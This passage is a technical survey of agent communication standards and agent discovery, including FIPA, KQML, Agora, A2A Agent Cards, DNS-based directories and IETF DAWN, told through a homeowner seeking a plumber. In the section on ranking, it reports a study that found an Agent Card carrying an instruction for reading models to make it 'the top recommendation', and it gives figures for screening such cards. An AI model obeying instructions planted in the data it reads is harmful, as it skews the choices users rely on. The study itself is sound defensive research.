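PG stands for a persistent goal, one that an agent keeps until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible. Under the annex, *i* must positively believe that *j* has no such goal. If the household doesn't know whether B already plans to come, it may send the request under the main text, because it doesn't believe that B intends to come. Under the annex it may not, because it would have to believe that B doesn't intend to come. FIPA stated that the annex added nothing new, so the difference looks like an oversight, which suggests that such definitions were hard to keep consistent even for the people who wrote them.

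FIPA defined "propose" in terms of "inform". By proposing, B's agent informs the household that it will intend to do the repair for $90 once the household wants it to. An acceptance informs B's agent that the household does want it to. After both messages, B's agent ought to have an intention, but that is a state of the agent, not an obligation to the household. "Cancel" only tells B's agent that the household no longer intends the repair to happen, which FIPA noted is not the same as asking B to stop. To ask that, the household has to send another request, which B may ignore.

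### Checking a private belief

Suppose B's agent informs the household that B is free on Thursday when B's calendar is full. The agent has broken FIPA's rule, since it doesn't believe what it sent, but the household can't prove that. The household can see the messages and whether a van turns up on Thursday. If no van comes, B may have lied, taken an emergency job on Wednesday, or had a flat battery. The rule concerns what B's agent believed on Monday, and there is no record of that outside B's software.

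Labrou and colleagues point out that an agent complies with FIPA-ACL if the preconditions hold when it sends a message, whatever the receiver does afterwards. Checking whether the message had its intended effect therefore doesn't show whether the sender complied. The sender can violate only the preconditions, which outsiders can't see.

Inspecting B's software might not settle the matter either. FIPA did not require agents to store beliefs or goals explicitly, and accepted that a goal might exist only in the assumptions behind an ordinary Java program. If B's agent replies "free on Thursday" to every enquiry without looking at a calendar, one inspector could conclude that it believes B is always free, and another that it has no beliefs at all. Munindar Singh has made this objection since 1998. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argues that when different people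 build agents in different ways, the agents' beliefs and intentions "cannot be uniformly determined". Singh's alternative, which a later section covers, defines messages by the public commitments they create. FIPA acknowledged that it had not worked out how to test whether an agent complied, and left the problem for future work.

Sincerity raises a further difficulty. FIPA recognised that an agent might have reasons not to be sincere, such as protecting confidential information, but put such cases outside the scope of its specification. Plumbers competing for a job have such reasons. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) sets out the positions of nine researchers who had been debating the subject since 2009. They disagreed on much, and Singh wanted to give up on a general-purpose ACL. But all nine agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable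 for open systems, in which independent agents deal with one another, and that meaning should rest on social relations rather than mental states.

Labrou and colleagues had already given the critics the best available reply. They were not neutral, since Finin, one of the group, had helped design KQML, but they conceded that there might never be a satisfactory test of compliance. They argued that this would disappoint theorists more than programmers, most of whom followed their own intuitive sense of "tell" anyway and wanted practical services, such as a place to register an agent. They also denied that KQML had failed. They said its versions didn't work together mainly because research groups had gained nothing from making them do so, and that the lack of an official specification had left room to experiment.

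They saw more promise in conversation patterns, which focus on the messages an agent sends rather than what it believes. Anyone who can read the messages can tell whether B's agent reported a finished job without ever having bid for it. This is an improvement, but a false message still goes undetected if it is sent when the pattern allows it. The reply as a whole works well for laboratories that have no motive to deceive each other, but much less well for a household about to pay a stranger.

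### The cost of a shared vocabulary

Even a perfect definition of "propose" would not specify what B's agent is proposing. For that, KQML and FIPA-ACL relied on ontologies, which somebody has to write. Whoever wrote one for home repair would have to decide whether "price" includes parts and tax, and whether a dripping tap counts as a leak. Every plumber's programmer would then have to write code that treated the terms that way. If one of the plumbers started to install heat pumps, the ontology and the other programs that dealt with heat pumps would need new terms.

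*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent protocols, attributes much of the difficulty of using the older languages at scale to this dependence on handmade ontologies. FIPA-ACL content could in principle be in any language, but Labrou and colleagues note that an agent also needed some knowledge of SL, FIPA's own logical language, to process certain messages properly, including requests.

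Supporters of ontologies responded with better tools. Researchers at Stanford built a set of them around a language called Ontolingua, so that groups in different places could assemble a vocabulary from existing modules, check it for contradictions and publish it on a shared server. These tools made an ontology easier to write, but did less to help with the harder task of persuading competing businesses to use the same one.

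A shared ontology does not remove all ambiguity. FIPA warned that the sender and receiver might interpret a referring expression differently. If the house has two upstairs bathrooms, B can't tell from a precise definition of "tap" which tap "the upstairs tap" refers to.

### When a language model reads the message

Language models can communicate without most of this formal structure. B's agent can write "I can come Thursday, $90 including parts, unless the pipe is cracked", and the household's assistant can act on it without a formal definition of "cracked" or a special field for the "unless" condition. The plumber who starts offering heat pumps can simply mention them in messages.

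But free text brings back ambiguity. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that requests a temperature in Fahrenheit when the other agent's tool returns Celsius. The model has to detect the mismatch and convert the figure. A fixed format lets a programmer deal with units once, whereas a model handling free text has to get them right every time and may not respond the same way twice.

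Yuan and colleagues give the example of a travel agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield." A person would ask which Springfield, because there is one in Illinois and another in Massachusetts. Current protocols can deliver the instruction and confirm that it is well formed, but they have no built-in step for asking. The household's "by Friday" is also ambiguous. B's agent may treat Friday evening as soon enough, but the homeowner is leaving on Friday morning.

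The survey compares how 18 protocols deliver messages, structure them, and ensure that both sides interpret them the same way. Yuan and colleagues found increasingly mature support for the first two. For the third, most protocols offered little to help agents clarify a request, establish shared context or verify that a result matched what the sender meant. Developers fill the gap with instructions to the model and custom code around it. This brings back some of the custom integration work that a standard was supposed to remove, and makes that work harder to see. Petrova and colleagues had noted a year earlier that interpretation was moving into the model.

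Despite this criticism, a language model can reply "Which Springfield?" in plain text, and a good one often will. But there is no rule about when it must ask, and the other side has no way to know whether it considered the question. The old languages were not much better on this point. FIPA's compulsory "not-understood" message covers only the failures that an agent notices, so an agent that confidently picks the wrong Springfield won't send it.

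### Agora: writing a routine when it pays

Marro and colleagues proposed a way to combine free text with fixed formats. Their system, Agora, is unrelated to the auction method of the same name. It starts from what they call the Agent Communication Trilemma, a conflict between three aims:

- versatility, or support for many kinds of message;
- efficiency, or low computing and network costs;
- portability, or little work for the people who implement the protocol.

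A banking standard with a fixed set of terms is efficient and easy to adopt, but it can't be used for other fields, such as plumbing. Ontologies can describe almost anything but require a lot of programming. Natural language is versatile and needs little programming, but every message requires running a model, which takes a lot of computation.

In Agora, agents choose how to communicate according to how common the exchange is. They use existing hand-written software for very common exchanges and natural language for rare ones. For exchanges that fall between the two, they agree on a format and have their models write routines, which are short programs that handle the format without calling a model again. If a routine fails, the agents return to natural language.

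They record each agreement in a protocol document, a plain-text description with everything an agent needs to implement it. The document's name is a hash, a short code calculated from the text, so any change to the text changes the name and no central authority has to assign names. A message contains this hash, the content, and one or more addresses where the document can be downloaded. An agent that hasn't seen the document can download it, check it against the hash and start using it, even if two strangers wrote it.

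In the first demonstration, one agent managed bookings for guided tours of London and the other supplied weather forecasts. They began in plain English, at an average cost of $0.020 per exchange. They then agreed that the tour agent would send a place and a date, and that the weather agent would return the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the conditions. Negotiating this and writing the routines cost $0.043, so the agreement paid for itself by the third exchange. The agreement was, in effect, a small ontology for weather forecasts, with the units specified.

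In the leak example, a routine is useful to B's agent, which receives messages from households all over town, but not to a household that calls a plumber once a year. Agora lets the household use a model to fill in the agreed fields while B's agent reads them with a routine.

The larger demonstration, also in 2024, had 85 assistants and 15 agents offering services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery, running on three models. Marro and colleagues gave them 1,000 requests. The model fees were $36.23 with natural language throughout and $7.67 with Agora. The gap widened as agents shared more protocol documents. Some requests also led to chains of work, though no agent had information about the whole chain. For example, a restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service checked the traffic with another agent.

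The set-up favoured Agora in some respects. Routines save the most when a few assistants send a large share of the requests, as they did here, and the researchers had told each agent in advance which others it could contact. The saving is also only in fees, so it does not show whether the routines answered as accurately as the models they replaced.

Later assessments of Agora are mixed. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) presents protocol documents as an effective answer to the trilemma. Sander and colleagues are less convinced, because negotiating a format uses tokens and takes time. They note that A2A and most of the other protocols they studied avoid this by offering several ready-made formats. The weather example suggests that both views have merit, since the negotiation cost more than two ordinary exchanges but then replaced all the later ones. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging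 AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares the security of Agora with that of MCP, A2A and ANP, another protocol whose agents can negotiate formats.

*Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether two agents that each have a model write code from the same protocol document get programs that behave alike. It used DelftClaw, a related system that addresses two weaknesses Emilov identified in Agora. Agora makes worked examples in a protocol document optional, and it sets no limits on what the generated code may do, although the document may come from a stranger. In DelftClaw, the code must reproduce the document's examples before an agent uses it, and the code has no access to files or the network.

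Emilov had three Claude models write 360 programs from four carefully prepared documents. Every program passed the examples and behaved as the document specified. When the models also wrote the documents, two programs by the same model behaved alike in only 79% to 96% of cases, depending on the protocol. Programs by different models behaved alike in 76% to 92% of cases for three of the protocols, but in only 24% for the most complicated, which transferred files in several parts.

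All three models came from one company, so the test doesn't show whether a Claude model's program would work with one from a competitor's model. The household and the plumber may well use agents built on models from different companies. Those agents could confirm by hash that their copies of the document are identical and still disagree about what to do when a message arrives out of order.

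## How agents find one another

Smith's processors could announce a task to every machine on their network, but an assistant on a phone can't announce a household's leak to the whole internet. To send a request, it first has to turn a description such as "a plumber in this town" into an address. The usual solution is a directory, a service that stores descriptions of agents and answers queries about them.

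### Recommend, recruit or broker

In KQML, an agent called a facilitator does this work. As *Facilitators and Mediators* explains, a facilitator keeps a register of services, forwards messages to them and matches agents that need information with agents that have it. Plumber B's agent would first send the facilitator an "advertise" message listing the kinds of message B will answer. According to *A proposal for a new KQML specification*, advertising commits B to accepting and processing those messages.

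A household that wants a price can then use the facilitator in three ways:

- If it asks the facilitator to recommend an agent, the facilitator forwards B's advertisement and the household contacts B itself.
- If it asks the facilitator to recruit an agent, the facilitator passes the question to B, and B replies directly to the household.
- If it asks the facilitator to broker the exchange, the facilitator passes the question to B, collects the answer and hands it back.

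For a single question, the choice makes little difference. It matters much more if the household subscribes to updates on the repair, because a broker has to receive and resend every one. Leaving out B's original advertisement, the facilitator handles this many messages:

| Method | One answer | Twenty updates |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | 2 | 2 |
| Recruit | 2 | 2 |
| Broker | 4 | 42 |

KQML's designers treated finding the facilitator as a separate problem with several possible solutions. In one project, PACT, all the agents shared a central facilitator and received its address when they started up. In other applications, each network domain by convention had a facilitator on a machine called "facilitator", and every agent registered with it on starting up and unregistered on shutting down. A facilitator with no suitable advertisement could query a facilitator in another domain.

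For a national network, *Facilitators and Mediators* suggested borrowing from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. Several groups returned to DNS in 2026.

### FIPA's two directories

FIPA separated looking up an agent by name from searching for a service. Its agents run on platforms, each consisting of the machines and software that host a group of agents. According to the tutorial *FIPA Compliant Agents*, every agent must register with its platform's Agent Management System, which works like the white pages of a phone book. The Directory Facilitator, which is optional, works like the yellow pages. The household can get plumber B's address from the white pages if it knows the name, but it needs the yellow pages if it knows only that it has a leak.

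An agent searches by sending a partly completed description. FIPA made every field optional in August 2000 for this purpose, according to its *Agent Management Specification* (2001). The household could fill in "leak repair", leave the name and address blank, and get back the matching entries.

FIPA also provided for federated directories, which register with one another so that a search can continue from one platform to the next. However, version 1.3.3 of FIPA-OS, a toolkit for building FIPA agents, had no way to register directories with one another across platforms. Duzlevski's *Lookup agent* describes a workaround, an agent that read a list of other platforms from a settings file, registered itself with each of their directories and ran searches on behalf of other agents. This worked as a proof of concept, but it relied on someone writing the list in advance.

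### Matchmaker or broker

FIPA's yellow pages and KQML's "recommend" are forms of matchmaking, in which a go-between supplies names and the agents then communicate directly. A broker instead passes messages between them. Decker, Sycara and Williamson (1997), in *Middle-Agents for the Internet*, ran early experiments on the trade-off between the two, looking at load balancing, robustness, privacy and how well each handles changes in agents' preferences or abilities.

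Suppose every household in the town with 1,000 households and 30 plumbers has a burst pipe in the same week and wants twenty updates. A broker would handle 42,000 messages and a matchmaker 2,000. But the broker can see which plumbers are busy and send the next job elsewhere, while a matchmaker that gives everyone the same list may send most of the town to the first plumber on it.

The matchmaker and the broker are both single points of failure. If the matchmaker goes down, households that already have a plumber's address can carry on, and only new searches stop. A broker failure also cuts off every job in progress. Running a second copy helps in either case, though the broker's copy would need an up-to-date record of all open conversations.

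*Brokering and Matchmaking for Coordination of Agent Societies*, a survey by Klusch and Sycara, describes a classification by Decker and colleagues that sorts go-betweens by who knows what at the start. A broker seems at first to offer the most privacy, because the household and the plumber never learn about each other directly. With a matchmaker, anyone can read what the plumbers offer, but a household can browse the listings without revealing its preferences. A blackboard reverses this, with households posting what they want and plumbers reading the posts.

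Klusch and Sycara point out that the classification leaves out what the parties learn later. A broker that handles a town's repairs for a year will know which households pay late and which plumbers cut prices in a quiet week. They also ask whether the broker can be trusted not to resell such information. The broker therefore protects the household and the plumber from each other, but both have to depend on it.

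### A2A's fixed address

A2A does without a go-between in its simplest form. Each agent's owner publishes an Agent Card at the same place on the owner's own website. If plumber B owns the domain plumber-b.example, discovery works like this:

1. The assistant gets the domain name from the homeowner, an old invoice or some other source.
2. It adds the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` and requests that file, just as a browser requests a page.
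3. B's server returns the card, which lists B's skills and the addresses where its agent accepts tasks.
4. The assistant decides whether B suits the job and picks the first listed address whose connection type it supports.
5. It sends the task there, and B's agent can require a login.

Ghumare warns developers not to put the card itself behind a login, because a new client couldn't read it. Until 30 July 2025 the file was called `agent.json`, so a client that follows an early guide looks in the wrong place. Having one fixed file per domain was also awkward for companies with many agents. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that A2A now lets a domain publish a catalogue at a second fixed path, with a link to each agent's card.

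The alternatives are static configuration and registries. With static configuration, a programmer puts the card or its address into the client's code or settings. This is fine for a company's own agents, but Tech Times' *AI Agent Discovery Gets Open DNS Standard* (2026) notes that a hardcoded address breaks when the agent moves. A registry is a directory that lists many agents. The A2A Project allows registries but has not defined a standard way to query them, so a client that works with one may need new code for another.

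The fixed address only helps a client that already knows the domain. Our homeowner has a leak and no plumber, so there is no domain to put in front of the path. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The probe would have missed agents on private networks, and probably many on subdomains such as agents.example.com, so 310 is not a count of all A2A agents. But with so few cards among so many domains, a client can't realistically find an agent by trying domains at random, so somebody has to search in advance and keep the results.

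### What fills the gap

Jimenez and colleagues, who work at the telecoms company Ericsson, compared fifteen approaches to discovery across five situations. These range from a fixed set of agents that comes with an application to a free search of the internet. Agent Cards suited only one of the five, in which the client already knows which partner it wants. No approach suited all five. The main ones differ in where the description is stored and what the client needs to begin:

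| Approach | Where the description is | What the client needs first |
|---|---|---|
| A2A's fixed address | The agent owner's website | The owner's domain |
| MCP Registry | A central catalogue | The catalogue's address |
| Agent Network Protocol | The owner's website, with indexes elsewhere | The domain or an index |
| AGNTCY's directory | Servers run by many organisations | A skill from a standard list |
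| DNS-AID | A document that a DNS record points to | The owner's domain |

The MCP Registry is the simplest of these. MCP has no way to find servers, the programs that offer tools and data to an AI assistant, so users have to set up each connection. The MCP project opened a preview of the registry, a central catalogue of public servers, in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Server owners write their own entries. The registry checks that they control the name they publish under, but it doesn't check the quality of their servers. Users can report spam, malicious code or impersonation, and the maintainers can remove the entry. The catalogue lists only MCP servers, so it wouldn't help the household find a plumber's A2A agent.

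The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name that its owner controls and that leads to a document containing the owner's public keys. ANP keeps this document on an ordinary web server, despite the word "decentralised". The identifier doesn't help anyone find an agent they have never heard of, so ANP relies on indexing services that work much like search engines. These services visit domains to collect agents' descriptions, and agents can also submit their own. Jimenez and colleagues note that ANP has no rules for sharing entries between these services, so an agent that appears in one index may be missing from another.

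AGNTCY, an open-source project backed by Cisco, goes furthest towards search by ability. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory stored in a distributed hash table, which is a lookup table divided among many computers. The client sends the name of a skill and gets back identifiers for the records of agents with that skill. It then looks up which servers hold those records and downloads them. Because the two lookups are separate, plumber B can move its record to another server without anyone having to rebuild the list of leak repairers. Each identifier is a hash of the record, just as Agora identifies protocol documents by their hashes.

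A query must name one skill and can add fields of work or special features. The result is the overlap of the lists:

*matches* = *P*(skill) ∩ *P*(field) ∩ *P*(feature)

Suppose 30 records list leak repair, and 12 of them also list emergency call-outs. A household that asks for both gets 12 records. But if the emergency list is missing from the directory, the client ignores that condition and gets all 30. The household may then waste time on plumbers who don't do emergencies.

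The standard list of skills brings back the problem of shared vocabularies. According to Jimenez and colleagues, it has 15 main categories, such as computer vision and security, with more than 100 skills beneath them. A plumbers' association could publish its own branch, but software that didn't know the branch could not interpret its terms. Jimenez and colleagues consider the directory the most complete federated one in their survey, but it does not directly index A2A's Agent Cards, and other systems have not adopted its record format.

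Several other proposals build on DNS. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation took on one of them, DNS-AID, with initial code from the network company Infoblox. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* (2026) gives the naming pattern `_chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com`, which combines the agent's name, its protocol and its owner's domain. The DNS record at that name contains connection details, the location of a document describing the agent's abilities, and a hash of that document. Digital signatures let a client check that nobody has forged the record. An owner needs no new servers, and no single company runs the directory.

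Help Net Security lists search by capability as one use of DNS-AID, alongside lookup by name and reading a domain's index of agents. Jimenez and colleagues classify it more cautiously, as working within one domain at a time and without semantic lookup (search by what an agent can do). On that view, DNS-AID is a better way to reach B's agent from B's domain, but it does not solve the homeowner's problem. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes a rival scheme from Verisign that adds two types of DNS record, one for an agent's connection details and one for an index of agents.

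### DAWN's narrow charter

In October 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a charter for a working group on discovery called DAWN. Under the charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the group will define how a client obtains the minimum public information about an agent or other AI resource. Examples include its type, how to reach it, which protocol it uses and what services it has. The charter covers three settings:

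- a local network, such as all the agents in a shop;
- an organisation, such as all the agents available to its employees;
- cooperating parties that already trust each other, such as a company and its customers, over the public internet.

DAWN's charter excludes open-ended search, semantic matchmaking, ranking and selection. It also excludes catalogues of capabilities, indexes of the wider internet and methods for judging whom to trust, though a later charter may add some of these. An existing customer of plumber B could therefore use DAWN's standard to find B's booking and billing agents, but a homeowner looking for a plumber could not use it to find B.

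The organisers began with a broader aim. Their July slides, IETF's *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities*, listed one agent searching for another with specific capabilities as a principal use. According to the IETF's ballot on *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), Roman Danyliw blocked a draft of the charter in August, asking how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the internet. Mohamed Boucadair asked whether the client would always start with a known name. The approved charter addresses Danyliw's point by requiring an existing trust relationship. It addresses Boucadair's question less directly. The group's new title refers to agents "with names", but a client may also discover a catalogue that leads to other agents.

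Some engineers doubted that such a narrow task was worth doing. The IETF (2026) minutes of a meeting in Vienna on 21 July record that Eric Rescorla complained the group would solve a problem "that is really easy" and had no plan for anything difficult. Benjamin Schwartz gave a familiar example of the problem, "Can anyone here print a PDF?", which existing DNS methods handle for printers. Pete Resnick thought Rescorla was right if the minimum information was only an opaque identifier, but that there was real work to do if it included something more interesting.

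Rescorla, however, considered discovery at internet scale implausible and was not asking the group to take on that problem. Jonathan Rosenberg called it unsolvable and wanted to stay inside a single organisation, where existing directory standards already provided much of what was needed. Jari Arkko agreed that existing protocols could handle some simple cases, but thought that finding an agent through a known and trusted party was a realistic task. Ted Hardie advised the group to avoid the problem of a shared vocabulary and instead look for proprietary systems that people already used successfully and make those work together. Éric Vyncke, the IETF director responsible for the meeting, defended a narrow scope as the way to get a working group that finished something.

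The approved charter falls somewhere in between by Resnick's test. A list of services is more than an opaque identifier, but the ban on capability catalogues keeps the list short. The narrow task still seems worthwhile, because the DNS schemes disagree even on which record type to use, and a client now has to support each one separately. But Rescorla's description of the task as easy is hard to dispute. Pranyumna Chari raised the case of businesses dealing with consumers, where the two sides share no domain or trust arrangement. The charter doesn't cover this case, which is also the household's.

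### Who decides which plumber comes first

Someone still has to rank the plumbers. If a directory returns only three of the town's 30, the assistant will invite only those three to bid. The best plumber may then be left out, even if the bidding is fair.

The open designs mostly leave this decision to others. AGNTCY's directory returns matches in no specified order, and ranking is left as a later addition. The MCP Registry leaves curation to marketplaces attached to particular AI assistants, and these marketplaces can add to its entries and choose how to present them. Whoever runs the directory that an assistant consults by default therefore has the most influence. That operator could favour its own customers, sell the top places, or rank badly, and a homeowner who saw only three names would have trouble telling which of these had happened.

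Large cloud companies are well placed to take that role. InformatiqueNews' *DNS-AID transforme le DNS en annuaire pour agents IA* lists agent registries or management systems from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM, and describes most as tied to their provider's own products. They mainly help businesses keep track of agents they already use. Google's registry requires permission even to look up an agent's address, according to Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint*. The danger of biased ranking is for now an inference from how the systems work, and none of these facts are evidence that it happens. But a company that already runs such a registry would have a head start in opening one to the public.

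Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* reports that Infoblox and the domain seller GoDaddy argue that decisions about trust should depend on open signals that anyone can verify, not on one vendor's private reputation scores. Both companies would benefit from a scheme that gives every agent a domain name, because they sell domains and DNS services. But domain sellers would have less power over the household's choice than a directory operator, since they can charge plumber B for a name but can't put B below A in a list.

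Agents' cards can also include text meant to influence the ranking. Among the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected, one for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein included the instruction that it "should be the top recommendation". The card passed the format checks, and a language model choosing between agents would read the instruction along with the rest of the card. Human reviewers rated this card malicious, 27 others suspicious and the remaining 282 harmless.

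A directory therefore has a good reason to screen its entries, but screening gives the operator another way to shut out honest agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had nine language models judge the same cards. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the 28 bad cards and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the harmless ones. Phi-4 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 46.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, GPT-5.5 would wrongly flag one or two of 30 honest plumbers, and Phi-4 would wrongly flag about 14.

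Competition between directories would limit the power of any one operator. The MCP Registry lets anyone build a new directory from its data. The *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* is a draft standard for searching across linked directories, meant to let AI models find agents much as search engines find web pages. With a common way to search, the household's assistant could query several directories and merge the results. It would depend less on each directory's ranking, but the company that supplies the assistant would decide how to order the merged list.

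## How agents declare what they can do

A directory can search only the descriptions that agents' owners give it, and the household's assistant has little other information when it compares three unfamiliar plumbers. Around 2000, researchers wrote these descriptions in formal terms that a program could compare. An A2A Agent Card still has some formal fields, but it describes the work itself in ordinary sentences for a language model to read. In both cases the owner writes the description, and the format doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

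### Matching by equal values

Plumber B registers a service description to offer leak repair through FIPA's yellow pages. FIPA defined fields for the service's name, type and owner, and for the conversation patterns, ontologies and content languages it supports. Anything specific to plumbing goes into a list of properties, each with a name and a value, such as "area" and "north side".

A search finds an entry only if every value in the search equals a value in the entry. A household that searches for "leak-repair" will miss a plumber who registered "fix-leaks". It also can't search for a call-out fee under $100, because the value 100 matches only 100. An example in FIPA's own specification breaks this rule. It presents a search as matching the entry for a traffic camera's agent, but the search specifies two content languages and the entry lists only one.

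### Inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects

In *Larks*, Sycara, Widoff and colleagues (2002) present LARKS, a language designed to let a directory recognise a suitable agent even when the request and the agent's own description use different words. LARKS describes a service by its inputs, its outputs, and the conditions on each. For a leak repair, the inputs might be an address and a description of the problem, and the outputs a date and a price. A precondition might be that the address is in town, and an effect that the leak has stopped.

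Their worked example is a request to sort a list of at most 100 whole numbers. One agent advertises that it sorts lists of real numbers or text. The directory compares the two in three steps:

1. Types: a list of whole numbers is also a list of real numbers, so the agent can accept the input.
2. Preconditions: the requester will send at most 100 items. The agent sets no limit, so any list the requester sends is acceptable.
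3. Effects: the requester wants the larger numbers first, and wants every item in the input to appear in the output. The agent declares both.

In symbols, the agent fits if

*Pre*(request) ⇒ *Pre*(agent) and *Post*(agent) ⇒ *Post*(request)

where *Pre* stands for the conditions on the input, *Post* for the conditions on the output, and ⇒ for "implies". Sycara and colleagues call this a plug-in match, because the agent can take the place that the request describes. The match doesn't work in reverse. An agent that sorts only short lists of whole numbers is no use to someone with a list of names.

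Even this small description is incomplete. Both sides require every input item to appear in the output, but neither forbids extra items, so an agent that added its own numbers would still meet every written condition.

Comparing logical conditions takes a lot of computing, and no program can settle every case. LARKS therefore uses a simpler test, which looks for one rule inside another. A match that this test finds is sound, but it misses some real ones. LARKS also runs cheaper filters first. One compares keywords, and another gives each word in an advertisement the weight

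*weight* = (uses in this advertisement) × log(*N* / uses in all advertisements)

where *N* is the number of advertisements. If 30 plumbers each use the word "plumber" once, its weight is log 1, or zero. If only three of them mention frozen pipes, "frozen" gets a weight of log 10 in those three and helps to pick them out.

A third filter scores the similarity of the two descriptions between 0 and 1, partly from how often words occur together in the *Wall Street Journal*, an odd source for comparing software descriptions. The sorting agent scores only 0.64, although it can do everything the request asks. With a cut-off of 0.7, the full set of filters would discard it. Users could switch filters off, but Sycara and colleagues gave no figures for accuracy or speed to help them choose.

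### From LARKS to OWL-S

The same approach soon spread to web services, which are programs that other programs call over the web. In *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities*, Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues (2002) argued that the registries of the time could not match services by meaning, and proposed describing services in a formal language called DAML-S. In *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, Martin, Paolucci and colleagues presented its successor, OWL-S, as a way to add meaning to existing service descriptions. *Capability Matching and Similarity Reasoning* outlines a matching method for OWL-S. The method checks whether the requested and offered inputs and outputs are related in an ontology (for example, "kitchen tap" is a kind of "tap"), then uses logic to compare preconditions and effects.

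Inputs and outputs alone are a weak guide to what an agent does. A plumber's agent and an estate agent's valuation service might both take an address and return a price, so a search for one could also return the other. In 2003 Evan Wallace, an engineer at the US standards agency NIST, asked Paolucci how the group planned to reduce such false positives. Wallace noted that the group had not presented an ontology detailed enough to prevent them, and thought one could be hard to build with the languages available. Preconditions and effects would distinguish the two services, but someone has to write them.

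The main drawback was the effort of writing the descriptions. Sycara and colleagues had rejected older specification languages partly because people needed considerable training to read and write them. LARKS requires less training, but plumber B would still need someone to write if-then rules and define terms using a basic vocabulary that everyone shares. Mistakes are easy to make. In the LARKS paper's examples about computer prices, "LowPrice" means at least $1,800 in one definition and at most $1,800 in another, and a program would apply either one without flagging an error. The descriptions are also useful only if households' assistants write their requests with equal care.

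### A plumber's Agent Card

A2A asks much less of the owner. The central part of an Agent Card is its list of skills, and plumber B's might contain this one:

```
{
  "id": "leak-repair",
  "name": "Leak repair",
  "description": "Finds and repairs leaks in kitchens
                  and bathrooms, usually within two days.",
  "tags": ["plumbing", "leak", "repair"],
  "examples": ["Water is dripping under my sink.
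                Can you come by Friday?"],
  "inputModes": ["text/plain", "image/jpeg"],
  "outputModes": ["text/plain"]
}
```

Every skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and tags. The examples and the last two fields are optional. Those two fields replace the card's general list of accepted and returned file types. A skill has no fields for preconditions, effects, prices or areas served, so B has to put these in the description or leave them out. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the card's fields, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as things the agent is likely to succeed at.

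The rest of the card is more exact. It opens with a name, a description and a version number, then lists the agent's interfaces in order of preference. Each interface has an address, one of A2A's technical forms and a protocol version. Ghumare reproduces a sample card with six interfaces, which cover three technical forms in both version 1.0 and the older 0.3 so that clients of either version can connect. Every interface must offer the same operations, so the choice of interface doesn't affect what work the agent can do.

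Other fields state which optional features the agent has. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* backs these with named errors, which a client's software can recognise without interpreting any prose:

| Plumber B's card | What a client tries | Error it must get |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 1.0 and 0.3 | A request in version 2.0 | VersionNotSupportedError |
| Text and JPEG photos only | Sending a video of the leak | ContentTypeNotSupportedError |
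| No streaming | Asking for live updates over an open connection | UnsupportedOperationError |
| No push notifications | Asking B's agent to send updates to an address | PushNotificationNotSupportedError |
| A required extension | A request that doesn't declare support for it | ExtensionSupportRequiredError |

Ghumare describes the feature flags as a promise. The agent's obligation is clearest when it lacks a feature, because it must then refuse in a standard way. If B's card lists push notifications and they don't work, the household finds out when no notification arrives. An agent can also offer a fuller card to clients that log in, perhaps with extra skills for trade customers. If an agent declares this card but has never set it up, the specification does have a separate error for that case.

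Extensions let a group add fields or behaviour that the core protocol lacks. The agent lists each extension by a unique identifier, marks it as required or optional, and can attach settings. For example, the A2UI project has an extension for displaying visual interfaces. An agent that supports it lists the sets of components it can use, in a form that software can validate. A plumbers' association could define an extension with numeric fields for hourly rate and distance travelled. An assistant could then search for rates below $100, which FIPA's directory did not allow. The association would have to persuade both plumbers and developers of assistants to adopt the extension, much as it would with an ontology.

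### What software can check and what a model has to interpret

Software can confirm that a card has all the required fields, that an interface uses a supported version, and that the agent accepts photographs, but not that the agent can find a leak in one. "image/jpeg" describes only the file format, so a JPEG of any subject would pass the same check.

A language model has to read the description to determine what work the agent can do. This removes much of the labour that LARKS and OWL-S required, because a model can connect "water under the sink" with "leak repair", which share no words. But the model also has to decide whether "usually within two days" is good enough for a Friday deadline, and whether "kitchens and bathrooms" excludes the laundry room. Two assistants may reach different answers from the same card, whereas LARKS always gave the same result for the same two descriptions and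 settings, even if that result was wrong.

A sensible assistant would use both methods. It could first discard agents whose versions or file types don't fit, then have a model read the remaining descriptions and ask about anything that matters. For the leak, it should ask B directly about Friday instead of inferring the answer from "usually".

### Claims without proof

Nothing stops plumber C from copying B's skill word for word, whether or not C repairs leaks. FIPA acknowledged the same weakness in its directory, which did not restrict what agents registered or guarantee that any of it was accurate. Registering did not oblige an agent to do anything, so it could refuse a request for a service it advertised. KQML had been slightly stricter, since an agent that advertised committed to processing the messages it listed, though not to doing the work well.

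Owners of A2A agents can sign their agents' cards, but a signature proves only who published the card, not that its claims are true. Even an honest owner can publish a false claim, because the description may be out of date or the owner may overrate the agent.

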